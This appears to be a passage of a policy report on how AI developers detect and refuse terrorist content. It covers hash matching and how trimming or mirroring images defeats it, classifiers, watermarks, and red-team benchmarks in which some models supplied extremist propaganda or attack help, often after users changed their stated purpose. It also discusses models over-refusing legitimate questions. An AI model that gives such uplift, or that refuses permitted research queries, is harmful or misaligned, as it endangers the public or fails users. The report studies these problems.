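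One developer's choice can also affect many products. A bank's customer service tool, a creative-writing app and a chatbot may all run on the same model, and the Board warned that a restriction in that model can suppress a category of expression in all of them. Companies that build on the model may find the restriction hard to override. Douek worried about several companies setting a standard together, but the developer of a widely used model can set one alone. In the Board's tests, models refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments or leaders in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so the difference appeared outside the countries with those laws. They could not determine its cause.

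These objections apply to output rules as much as to entity lists, although a company using a public list could at least tell the user which group caused the refusal. The Board similarly asked developers to tell users clearly when law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to identify the restriction. Such a notice would not help if the developer did not know why the model had refused.

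### What critics have said about AI since 2025

The most detailed criticism of AI developers' rules comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) accepted that developers need safeguards against incitement to violence, but asked whether the limits were clear and proportionate. They gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. The models refused less often than those in the group's 2024 study, but the companies' usage policies were still vague and had little basis in international human-rights law. They warned that models could become "algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse".

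UN experts have addressed AI more generally. Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, examined the combined power of governments, platforms and AI companies in a report dated 11 June 2026, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*. A summary by the NGO GICJ lists generative AI among the technologies that may contribute to censorship if oversight is weak. Ben Saul, the rapporteur on counter-terrorism, wants people to be able to complain and obtain remedies when AI affects them, as quoted in *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*. He was discussing governments' use of AI against terrorism. It is reasonable to extend his principle to a chatbot's refusal, but the stakes are usually lower than when a state flags someone as a suspect.

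### How far the replies go

Defenders of refusals can point out that the user loses only the model's help, and can still write the text alone or try another chatbot. Tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues support the suggestion to try another chatbot, since models from xAI, Meta and Mistral engaged with controversial requests more openly than the others, while Alibaba's was exceptionally restrictive. This argument is good for a fluent writer with several chatbots to choose from, but much weaker for an aid worker who cannot read the Arabic statement that a model declines to translate, or for an employee whose company provides only one tool.

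If developers adopted a common list, users would also have less choice, because the models would tend to refuse the same requests. The argument that users can switch models also weakens the security case for refusals, since a recruiter can switch as easily as a journalist can. A refusal may still deter someone who is impatient or unskilled.

A second reply is that GIFCT's members decide for themselves whether to use the database and what to do about a match, although most used it at least in part by 2022, according to Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022). This answers the charge that GIFCT itself censors the internet, but does less to answer Llansó's point about incentives. Just Security reported that one small company at a 2019 event on GIFCT's future said it just wanted a plug-and-play list of hashes, because it had no capacity to moderate content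 itself. A small AI start-up could easily take the same view. Larger companies automate removals too, as Meta did with the Moscow clips, although that decision concerned its own bank, not GIFCT's.

GIFCT also requires its members to commit publicly to human rights, which gives critics a standard to hold them to, but companies can make such commitments and still fail seriously. Douek gave the example of the Global Network Initiative, which Google and Yahoo helped to establish in 2008 after human-rights scandals in China. Its audits of members did not reveal how much user data many of them were collecting and sharing with the American government. The public learned this only from Edward Snowden's leaks, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from the initiative.

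Meta published its human-rights policy three years before it removed the Moscow posts. The policy eventually helped the three users, because the Oversight Board relied on it to overturn a removal that Meta's content rules required. Anthropic accepted a similar commitment when it joined GIFCT, but it has not described an independent panel that could apply it to one of Claude's refusals.

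## Whether hashes and lists can recognise newly generated material

An independent panel could review an AI service's decisions about terrorist files only if the service found those files, and matching files against known material would miss much of what a chatbot handles. Heath warned that synthetic media can evade GIFCT's hash-sharing database, but he cited no measurements. His warning can be checked, because researchers had already measured how much a picture can change before its perceptual hash no longer matches the original's.

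### How close a copy has to be

Hash-matching software can recognise a file only if someone has already found a copy, judged it and stored its hash. Changing a single bit of the file is enough to prevent a cryptographic hash from matching, as McKeown and Buchanan noted in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022).

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook open-sourced in 2019, tolerates more changes to a picture. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) explains that PDQ reduces a picture to a coarse grid and measures how strongly each of 256 patterns of light and dark appears in it. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their 256 bits differ. PDQ's documentation, quoted on the software catalogue pkg.go.dev, recommends treating 31 or fewer differences as a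 match.

For two unrelated pictures, each bit of the hash is about as likely to differ as to match, so the expected number of differences is 256 × ½ = 128. If the bits are independent, the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 31 is then about 12 standard deviations below the average, and the chance that an unrelated picture would differ by 31 bits or fewer is roughly one in 10³⁷.

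Real photographs come close to this model. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr images and found an average difference of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The closest pair differed by only 10 bits, probably because some people had uploaded nearly identical photographs. They also altered 250,000 of the images and compared each altered version with its original.

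| Compared with the original | Average differing bits | Match at 31? |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture, heavily recompressed | 2.4 | Yes |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | Yes |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26 | Often, but not reliably |
| 5% trimmed from each side | 83 | No |
| Black border added | 101 | No |
| Mirror image | 127 | No |
| An unrelated picture | 128 | No |

Someone can therefore prevent a match by trimming the edges of a propaganda poster, without making the poster any less effective. Dalins and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, found the same weakness when they tested 225,887 images from child-abuse investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of copies converted to another format, but missed just over half of copies with a large, opaque logo added. Storing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions helped with cropped pictures, but the closest hash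 still differed by about 57 bits on average. A platform would have to nearly double its threshold to catch them, which would produce more false matches.

A newly generated image belongs in the last row of the table. It may show the same flag and slogan as a known poster, but unless it closely copies the poster's composition, its hash will be about as far from the poster's as an unrelated photo's would be. Heath's warning is right about images like this, but less clearly right about old footage edited with AI. Saltman and Gilmour described a version of the Christchurch video with "minions" cartoon characters placed over the victims, partly to evade detection. Whether its hash still matched the original's would depend on how much of each frame the cartoons covered.

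Text is harder still to match. Adding one comma changes a text's cryptographic hash, so it no longer matches the original's, and GIFCT's database contains very few texts. Some companies can still find altered texts. Meta told eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, that it used a hash called Nilsimsa to find known manifestos and similar writing on its platforms (eSafety, 2025). A Nilsimsa hash changes only slightly when someone edits a few words. Meta's staff compiled the collection of known texts, partly from material supplied by paid investigators.

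Nilsimsa could recognise a lightly edited manifesto that a user pasted into a chatbot, but it would be of little use against a leaflet the chatbot wrote itself. Two people who ask for the same leaflet will usually get different wording, and neither version has to share a sentence with anything in a database.

### What a list can recognise

A list of organisations does not have this weakness, because a newly generated picture can still contain a known emblem. Saltman and Gilmour explained that platforms use logo recognition, a form of computer vision, to find the insignia of violent groups in images. Engineers use the list to decide which insignia to include. Google used designations in a related way when it tested its chatbot, Gemini. eSafety asked whether Google had checked if the model could produce symbols associated with designated terrorist organisations. Google said it had, using sets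 of thousands of adversarial prompts that might include attempts to obtain terrorist material.

Logo recognition cannot detect material without a logo, and much AI-made extremist imagery may have none. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) classified 66 AI-generated images from /pol/, a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The researchers judged 19 racist and 19 antisemitic, with some images in both groups. Only six had Nazi-related imagery, the category closest to an organisation's branding. Recognisable people appeared in 46 images, and symbols such as the cartoon character Pepe the Frog appeared in 13. Pepe is not on any government's list, and a filter that blocked images of him would also remove many harmless jokes. The sample is small and comes from a forum known for this kind of content, so other sites may have more branded material.

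### What hashing can still do for an AI service

Hashing cannot judge a chatbot's new writing, but it is still useful for checking the files that users attach and the data on which developers train their models. It can also limit the spread of AI-made material. Once a moderator has found a generated video and added its hash to a shared database, other platforms can recognise copies of it. Some people will already have seen the video by then, and moderators will have to find each newly generated version separately.

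Child sexual abuse material provides the best evidence that matching is useful to an AI company. Anthropic publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC, the American centre that receives them:

| How Anthropic found the material, January to June 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hash match with known material | 12,614 |
| Classifier for previously unknown material | 2,018 |
| Other child exploitation, such as grooming | 193 |
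| Total reported by the company | 15,079 |

Hash matches led to about 84% of the reports, even though Anthropic's main product is a chatbot. Some people evidently upload files that investigators already know, so a database built for hosts can turn up thousands of files at a generative AI company. The figures don't measure what share of all such material was already known, because known files are much easier to find than new ones.

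Anthropic publishes no such figures for terrorist content. The number of matches could be much lower, since a propagandist has less reason to upload a finished video to a chatbot than to ask it for a new script. A match would also be weaker evidence of misuse, because journalists and moderators have legitimate reasons to upload such material.

### What Google told the Australian regulator

Google has described in unusual detail how it treated the two kinds of material in Gemini. In March 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's regulator, used its legal powers to question Google and five other services about terrorist and violent extremist content. Google's answers covered April 2023 to February 2024, and eSafety published them a year later.

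| Where Google checked | Child sexual abuse material | Terrorist and violent extremist material |
|---|---|---|
| Images uploaded to Gemini | Hash matching | A classifier trained to spot policy violations |
| Text prompts | Classifiers | Classifiers |
| Training data | Hash matching, classifiers and filtering of known web addresses | Filtering of known web addresses and other internal tools |
| Gemini's answers | Classifiers and human review of suspect samples | Classifiers and human review of suspect samples |

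GIFCT's list of connected services included Google but did not show whether its chatbot, Gemini, used the hash database. Google's answers to the regulator suggest that Gemini did not, at least in that period, although the company said it had access to the hashes. The classifier may have caught some of the files that the hashes would have matched. Google also said that it deliberately left some harmful content in its training data, with exceptions such as child abuse material, so that its models could recognise similar content later.

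The regulator, eSafety, also criticised Google after finding that YouTube and the file-storage service Drive looked only for exact copies of terrorist material. Five years earlier, Facebook had counted more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video. Google later said that YouTube's classifiers also detected altered copies and that Drive had a tool for finding partial matches between videos. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) then limited the finding to YouTube's hash matching.

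The same addendum corrected a more widely reported number. In March 2025 the regulator had announced that Google received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini, and news outlets including China Daily (2025) repeated the figure. The 258 reports covered everything Google reviewed under its "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover more than terrorist material. Another 86 reports concerned suspected child abuse material. Google could not tell the regulator how many reports of either kind had proved correct.

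Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of how much terrorist content Gemini produced. Users often report things that break no rule. On YouTube, Google removed fewer than 2% of the more than 32 million videos that users had flagged in six months of 2021. User reports also miss material, because a propagandist who gets a usable poster from Gemini will not report it. Google found no weaknesses related to terrorist material in its own adversarial testing of Gemini in the period, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding that testing was without a count of the prompts and failures.

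### How much propaganda is AI-made

The value of a hash database to hosts depends partly on how much propaganda is new. Tech Against Terrorism estimated in 2023 that there were about 5,000 AI-generated items a week, but gave no total to compare this with. Another early study, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, examined 286 images from supporters of Islamic State, though GNET (2024) acknowledged that one prolific account was overrepresented. Studies like these showed that extremists were using image generators and what they made with them, but could not show what proportion of all propaganda was AI-generated.

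Since then Islamic State's supporters have become more ambitious. A GNET chronology lists a video news bulletin with AI-generated presenters after the Moscow concert hall attack in March 2024, further bulletins that May about attacks in Afghanistan, and a guide to AI tools in April 2025. By 2026 supporters were making videos of dead leaders, according to 404 Media's report on *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026), a survey of the group's online networks by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The institute also found that the networks were altering old content to suit new platforms. Perceptual hashes can sometimes recognise these altered versions.

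Few researchers have measured AI's share of extremist material. The most useful figure comes from an analysis reported by GNET, which found generative AI content in only about 2% of X posts by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. The article described AI-made propaganda as more widespread on the far right than among jihadists. There were only isolated examples from al-Qaeda, and Islamic State's AI material came mostly from supporters rather than official accounts. This also weakens Tech Against Terrorism's practice of relying on official branding, because supporters don't need to use it.

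The overall share of posts made with AI can hide large differences between formats. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of ordinary political posts on X about an election, estimated that AI had generated about 12% of the images but only 1% of the texts. A tenth of the people who shared AI-made images accounted for 80% of them. If extremists behave similarly, an average across all their posts will understate the share of their images that AI made. The text figure is less certain than the image figure because AI writing is often hard to tell from a person's.

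A small share can still reach many people. After the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England, a new TikTok account posted AI-generated protest posters that quickly reached 57,000 views. CREST, a British centre for security research, reported that Tech Against Terrorism had linked their spread to coordinated bot networks.

On this evidence, hash matching remains worthwhile for hosts in 2026. If the British figure is at all typical, people still write, film or photograph most propaganda, and they repost a good deal of it. But the 2% figure is more than a year old, and image and video generators have improved since. The share matters much less to a chatbot's developer, because all the propaganda a chatbot writes is new.

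### Classifiers and their errors

To recognise new material, a developer needs software that responds to meaning. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook chart that puts PDQ among "syntactic" methods, which compare the visual structure of pictures, and machine learning among "semantic" ones, which compare what the pictures show. A classifier is a semantic method that learns from examples and can flag a recruitment speech nobody has seen before. Google told eSafety that it ran classifiers on both users' prompts and Gemini's answers. The classifiers could block a prompt, make the model try again for a safer answer, or stop an answer before the user saw it.

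Classifiers of extremist text produce more false alarms than hash matching does. In its press release, eSafety cited error rates as low as one in 50 billion for some hash-matching tools. That figure must refer to false matches, because the tools miss altered copies far more often. No classifier has a false-alarm rate close to that, and even a fairly accurate one can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare.

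Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to produce terrorist propaganda, and a classifier catches 90% of these attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 real attempts and flag 9,999 legitimate conversations, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. The developer could have people check the flagged conversations, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy, or could block them all, which would stop about a hundred legitimate conversations for every real attempt.

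The 90% figure is realistic because the classifier that the Christchurch Call Foundation tested did about as well. That classifier also raised no false alarms on 44 permitted texts, but this result is less informative because a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of such texts would still raise none about one time in ten. The assumed rate of one attempt in 10,000 is only illustrative, since no developer appears to have published the real rate.

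YouTube's appeals give limited evidence of errors in practice. During the period that the Australian regulator examined, users in Australia appealed against 251 removals of terrorist or violent extremist material that had begun with automated detection. YouTube reversed 17 of them, or about 7%. Human reviewers had seen most of the videos before YouTube removed them, so some of these mistakes were theirs. A chatbot answers within seconds, which leaves no time for a reviewer to correct the classifier first.

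### Watermarks and labels

A provenance mark records where an item came from. Google's SynthID places an invisible watermark in the pixels of Gemini's images, and Google designed the watermark to survive filters, colour changes and compression. For text, SynthID slightly adjusts the probabilities with which the model chooses each word. A detector can check whether the pattern of choices fits watermarked or ordinary writing. Some platforms also attach visible labels, such as Meta's "Imagined with AI", and hidden data to AI-made pictures.

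A host that found a new propaganda image could use these marks to learn which company's model had produced it and warn that company, which might then find the account responsible. Researchers could also use the marks to estimate how much propaganda is AI-made without judging by eye.

Gemini watermarks a birthday card and a recruitment poster in the same way, so a platform still needs a classifier or a person to identify the extremist material. Material without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because other generators may not add one and people who run open-weight models can switch it off. Rewriting a watermarked leaflet can also weaken the mark, because it replaces many of the word choices that carry it. Outsiders also need access to the detector. When Google answered the Australian regulator, business customers of its Vertex AI service could check content for their own watermarks,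 and some features were available to users of Search.

### Figures that would settle the question

AI developers already have much of the information needed to find out how useful the platforms' database would be to them. Anthropic's child-safety figures are a good model because they separate hash matches from material that only a classifier found. A similar table for terrorist content would need a few more numbers:

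- how many uploaded files the company compared with GIFCT's hashes, and how many matched;
- how many matches reviewers judged to be misuse, and how many came from research, journalism or moderation;
- how many prohibited prompts and answers classifiers found that hashes had missed;
- how many of the classifiers' alarms proved false.

If the match rate were close to zero, a chatbot developer would have good reason not to use the database. A rate like the one for child abuse material would justify connecting to it, although the hashes still wouldn't help the developer check the chatbot's own writing.

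GIFCT could supply the missing figure for hosts. Its members already label the hashes they submit, and could add a label for material they believe to be AI-made. Its annual report could then give the AI-made share of each year's new items, although members would sometimes guess wrong and the count would include only what they had found. GIFCT could also test the database directly by asking developers for a sample of extremist images their models had produced in safety tests and counting how many matched an existing hash. The PDQ measurements suggest that almost none would, except where the model had edited a known picture.

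## How AI models respond to extremist requests in tests

Models sometimes produce extremist images when testers ask for them, which is the only reason developers could give GIFCT such images from their safety tests. Researchers have measured how often models produce extremist text since at least 2024, when West Point, the US military academy, published "Generating Terror". The study covered 2,250 direct and indirect requests across five AI platforms, and Heath reported that safeguards failed at meaningful rates. Developers have replaced their models several times since then, so the study's results are mainly of historical interest.

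### How often models gave usable help

The test that covers the most models is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. Its researchers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four available only through their developers. The prompts came from a catalogue of 151 ways terrorists could use AI, of which the first run covered 26. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up questions and no second attempt after a refusal. To see how much the user's stated purpose mattered, the researchers also varied it while leaving the technical content unchanged.

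The researchers assessed both whether a model complied and whether its answer gave the user uplift, meaning help the user could not easily get without the model. As a baseline for uplift, they used software to run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's answer. A model could therefore comply without giving uplift if its answer only repeated what a search engine would return.

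| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that began with a refusal and then supplied the content | 15% |
| Compliance, depending on the purpose the user stated | 17% to 42% |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
| Refusals of requests about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms | About a third |

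The German broadcaster DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported that 32% of answers were usable. It also said that about a third of chatbots might help an attacker, but the 32% is a share of answers, not of chatbots. The problem was not confined to a few models. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information.

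Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with almost every request, which raised the average. If every model received the same number of prompts, the share of usable answers among the other 25 could be as low as 27%.

Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the two altered models. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated the safer models from the less safe ones. But the ranking depends on only about 90 answers per model, so small differences in rank mean little. Even if the answers were to a random sample of terrorist requests, a model that gave usable help a third of the time would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

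The results for different weapons are also hard to compare. Knives are easy to get and take little instruction to use, so an answer about knives may add less danger than one about explosives. Tech Against Terrorism itself warned that how dangerous a model's help is matters more than how often it declines.

The organisation offers to help developers build its catalogue of misuse into their testing, so poor results from AI models strengthen the case for its services. It paid for the benchmark itself, so no outside funder could influence the findings. In its announcement, the organisation does not say whether people or software graded the answers, or how often graders agreed. Independent researchers would need the prompts and graded answers to check the findings. Publishing them openly could help attackers, so controlled access would be safer.

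### Propaganda compared with attack planning

Attackers rarely need to name an organisation, so a list of organisations mainly affects propaganda and other support for a group. Tech Against Terrorism announced refusal rates for several kinds of weapon, but none for propaganda or recruitment, and no comparison between prompts that name a listed group and prompts that don't. The published results therefore show that many models give dangerous help, but not whether a list would have prevented any of it.

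*XGUARD*, which appeared a year earlier, uses 3,840 prompts generated by combining four formats, five kinds of speaker, three subjects, four aims, two stated uses and eight scenarios. The aims were propaganda, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. The speakers included a militant group, a political leader and a celebrity, but the researchers did not name any real organisation, so their results cannot show the effect of naming one either.

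| Model | Prompts that produced extremist content |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83% |
| Vicuna | 75% |
| Mistral | 71% |
| Llama 2 | 58% |
| Llama 3 | 3% |

All six were small open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers cautioned that the results might not apply to commercial systems. Still, the wide spread in results shows that models of similar size can behave very differently.

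Some of the spread in scores may come from the grading. The researchers used Llama 3 to judge whether each answer, including its own, was extremist, although they attributed its low score to frequent refusals. They also removed any closing discussion of risks before grading. An answer that quoted propaganda to criticise it, as OpenAI's Model Spec sometimes allows, could have counted as a failure once the criticism was removed.

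XGUARD does not report success rates for each aim, such as recruitment or attack planning, and its classification software was too inaccurate to show which of these a model produces more readily. The software put between 28% and 51% of a model's outputs in the right category, while random guessing among four equally common categories would get 25% right.

On the severity scale, answers from Gemma and DeepSeek clustered at the two levels that cover sympathy for extremist views and open propaganda, below the top level for recruitment and practical help. This roughly suggests that those models' failures involved writing propaganda more than planning attacks. However, the researchers treated passive sympathy as lawful speech in a democracy, so a developer may have good reason to allow some of the answers counted as failures.

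They also tried two remedies, with uneven results. Further training on labelled examples reduced Gemma's rate from 97% to 74% but raised Llama 2's from 58% to 95%. Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt reduced DeepSeek's rate from 83% to 44% but again made Llama 2 worse. A developer that used an entity list to choose training examples would face the same risk and would have to retest the model.

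### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's published scores come closer to separating propaganda from planning. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has one category for extremism and another for "violent illicit behavior", which includes help with violent acts. Neither matches propaganda or terrorist planning exactly, because the extremism category may include some practical help and the violence category can include attacks with no terrorist motive, such as robberies.

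OpenAI selected test conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use because earlier models had handled such cases badly. The scores measure how often a model avoided giving an answer that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for new versions of two of the models, used the same kind of test.

| Model | Extremism | Violent illicit behaviour | Extremism, with images |
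|---|---|---|---|
| **July card** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.5% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.1% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| **August card** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 94.3% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 95.7% | 93.0% |

In July, the three GPT-5.6 models did better on extremism than on violent illicit behaviour. In August, Sol and Luna did worse. OpenAI ran the August tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which may explain some of the change. The extremism test is also very small. All the text scores for extremism in the table are consistent with a test of 53 conversations. A score of 90.6%, for example, corresponds to 48 acceptable answers, and 94.3% to 50. If 53 is the right number, the apparent decline from the June version of GPT-5.5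 Instant to the August version of Sol is a difference of two answers. OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

The scores are not error rates for ordinary use. The conversations were unusually hard, which makes the models look worse, and OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers and other protections used in its products. OpenAI did not define extremism alongside the scores, though a footnote in the July card explained what it meant by gore. Readers can't tell which organisations the conversations concern, or whether they name any.

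In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all the company's safety evaluations. It also reported that Astra was safer when acting as an agent, including when users asked for help planning violent attacks. That result concerns violence in general rather than terrorism specifically.

In the same month, Anthropic reported less encouraging results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic gives the model on Claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests, which suggests that a model can behave differently in a chatbot than on its own. Anthropic's summary combines all the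 areas its usage policy covers, so it does not show whether extremism contributed to the decline. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) when it released the next versions in November.

Heath found that slightly older cards from OpenAI and Anthropic did not define extremism, and that Google's had no comparable mention of it. Without shared definitions, scores from different developers would not be comparable even if each developer published them. One company might count sympathetic commentary on an armed group as a failure, while another might count only praise for the group's attacks.

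### Longer conversations

Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum, because a determined user can keep trying after the first refusal. The best support for this is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study of conversations that grew gradually more extreme. The study, conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots and AI companions.

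The conversations dealt with antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, the researchers simulated a user who was first encountering extremist ideas, one whose beliefs were hardening, and one who was moving towards harmful action. They rated the risk of each system's responses from one to five. Among mainstream systems, the average rating rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Responses did not become much more cautious as the simulated user came closer to acting.

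Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, skewed the overall results by giving 162 high-risk responses out of 180. About one in 30 responses from mainstream systems was high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones because they were more likely to offer uncritical or emotional validation. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations while recognising the wider path towards radicalisation.

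Validating a conspiracy theory was the most common fault in the riskier responses, ahead of direct incitement. An entity list would catch little of this, because a user can discuss at length the idea that a secret group controls the government without naming any organisation. An output rule that prohibits only the promotion of violence could also miss it, because a chatbot can keep agreeing with the user without writing a slogan or a call to arms.

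The researchers' risk score is a judgement about the responses, because they did not measure whether real users became more extreme. Windeler and Rice plan to address another weakness, the quality of grading, in the conversation benchmark they are building. They will compare scores from software with those from human judges, and treat expert assessments as the standard. Their expert panel includes people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism. If software and experts often disagree, researchers will have reason to doubt earlier results that relied on automated grading alone.

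### Refusals of legitimate questions

A model could get a perfect refusal score on the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark by declining every request, because all the prompts asked for something harmful. Such a model would also refuse to help a student writing about al-Qaeda. Evaluators therefore need to report how often a model refuses harmless requests on the same subject, as well as harmful ones.

Developers measure over-refusal and report improvement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. In its card for Claude Opus 5, the company reported that the model's over-refusal rate was among the lowest in its recent comparisons. OpenAI reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. This is evidence that a developer can reduce either unsafe responses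 or over-refusal without increasing the other.

None of these results isolates questions about terrorism or gives separate rates for students, journalists and content moderators. A student may want the history of a group, a journalist may need a summary of its claim of responsibility, and a moderator may have to know what a slogan means before deciding whether to remove a post. A low average refusal rate across all sensitive subjects could hide frequent refusals of any of these requests.

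Tests on related subjects, such as those by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues and by the Oversight Board, give only indirect evidence of how AI models respond to extremist requests. The Christchurch Call Foundation's test is also only indirect evidence, because it used a classifier, which sorts finished text and does not answer or refuse questions.

Language is another source of error. Tech Against Terrorism tested only in English, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Some groups' names are also ordinary words, such as "Al-Shabaab", the name of a Somali jihadist group, which is Arabic for "the youth". A model that reacted to the name alone could refuse an Arabic speaker's question about youth unemployment. A test of over-refusal would need prompts written in Arabic by people who speak it, because translated English questions might not contain such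 ambiguities.

When Tech Against Terrorism changed only the user's stated purpose, the share of requests that models complied with changed by 25 percentage points. Taking such explanations into account helps genuine researchers, but it can also help people who lie, because a model cannot check whether an explanation is true. Accepting a false explanation does little harm when the question is about a group's history, but it could be disastrous when the request is for detailed help with explosives. Developers therefore have good reason to give the same explanation less weight as the possible harm increases.

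### How much AI help matters to terrorists

An accurate benchmark measures what models provide, but people can still disagree about how much difference that makes. Yuri Neves, an analyst at Moonshot, which works against online threats, asked DW whether AI gives people information they couldn't otherwise obtain. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism conceded that a determined person will eventually find most of it. But he argued that AI changes how quickly and easily people can get it, and that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can also act as a coach.

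Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches partly answers Neves's question, because it excludes responses that only repeat easily found information. It does not show whether a user would have found the same information after another day of searching, or could have put it into practice. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous. But he expects more attackers to use it, partly because people acting alone now turn to chatbots for support they once sought from planners in conflict zones.

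Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI provided practical help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases show that the threat is real, but not how many of the deaths AI caused, since some of the attackers would probably have gone ahead without it. The public record is also incomplete because investigators often withhold details of how a suspect used a chatbot.

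GNET described extremists as significantly behind cybercriminals in the sophistication and scale of their AI use. This supports the sceptics' view of the present threat but is less reassuring about the future, since terrorists could later copy criminals' methods.

Juelich's research on Boko Haram is the best evidence that terrorists' use of AI has gone beyond experimentation. In *the handler was the app*, Ingram writes that Juelich's 57 interviews also covered the group's rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. Ingram called the study the first field evidence of a terrorist organisation making advanced AI part of its routine. Fighters who had asked AI about jumping motorcycles over trenches later captured a base.

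AI's contribution to this episode is hard to isolate. Mechanics also modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised until they stopped falling. Juelich relied on former members' recollections and had no comparable unit that attempted the assault without AI. Her evidence makes a practical benefit likely but cannot show how large it was.

The motorcycle question also shows a limit of every test that counts refusals. It looks innocent, while most of those tests use requests that look harmful. The Washington Examiner reported that Juelich wants companies and governments to concentrate on this "operational middle ground", where AI helps armed groups with routine problems. Refusing more requests about explosives would not prevent that help, and models cannot reasonably refuse every question about motorcycles.

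The dispute over propaganda is more about persuasion and volume than access to secret information, since anyone could write a manifesto before chatbots existed. DW reported that the teenager who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in 2025 wrote his manifesto with help from ChatGPT, but this does not show that he needed ChatGPT to write one. Emily Klein, Neves's colleague, said there was not necessarily evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. She thought it could help a person move towards violence faster by validating grievances, the behaviour that Dukić and colleagues measured.

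### A test that changes only the name

Researchers can test whether entity lists improve a model's answers without first settling the dispute over how dangerous terrorists' use of AI is. They could write pairs of prompts that are identical except for the organisation's name, and compare how often a model refuses each version. One version would name a listed group, and the other an invented group described as having the same aims and methods. Further versions could use an obscure listed group, a group that only some governments have listed, and a peaceful organisation.

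The set would have to include legitimate questions as well as harmful requests, because a name could affect them in opposite ways.

| Type of request | Result if the name decides | Result if the content decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a group's history | More refusals for the listed group | Few refusals for either |
| Recruitment material | Refusals for the listed group, but compliance for the invented one | Refusals for both |
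| Ordinary appeal for donations | Refusals for the listed group only | Compliance for both |

If models refused more often for the listed group in the first two rows, that would count against relying on names. The same result in the third row would count in favour, because only the recipient makes such an appeal harmful. A mixed result is quite possible, and it would support using a list for financial and practical help but not for historical questions or propaganda.

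Matched pairs also let a small test detect smaller differences. Suppose a model refuses 60% of 200 legitimate questions that use an invented name and 68% of 200 that use a listed one. If the two sets of questions are unrelated, the margin of error on the eight-point difference is about nine points, so the result could easily be chance. If the questions are paired, and the model refuses only the listed version in 20 pairs and only the invented version in four, the margin falls to about five points, because differences between the questions themselves no longer add noise.

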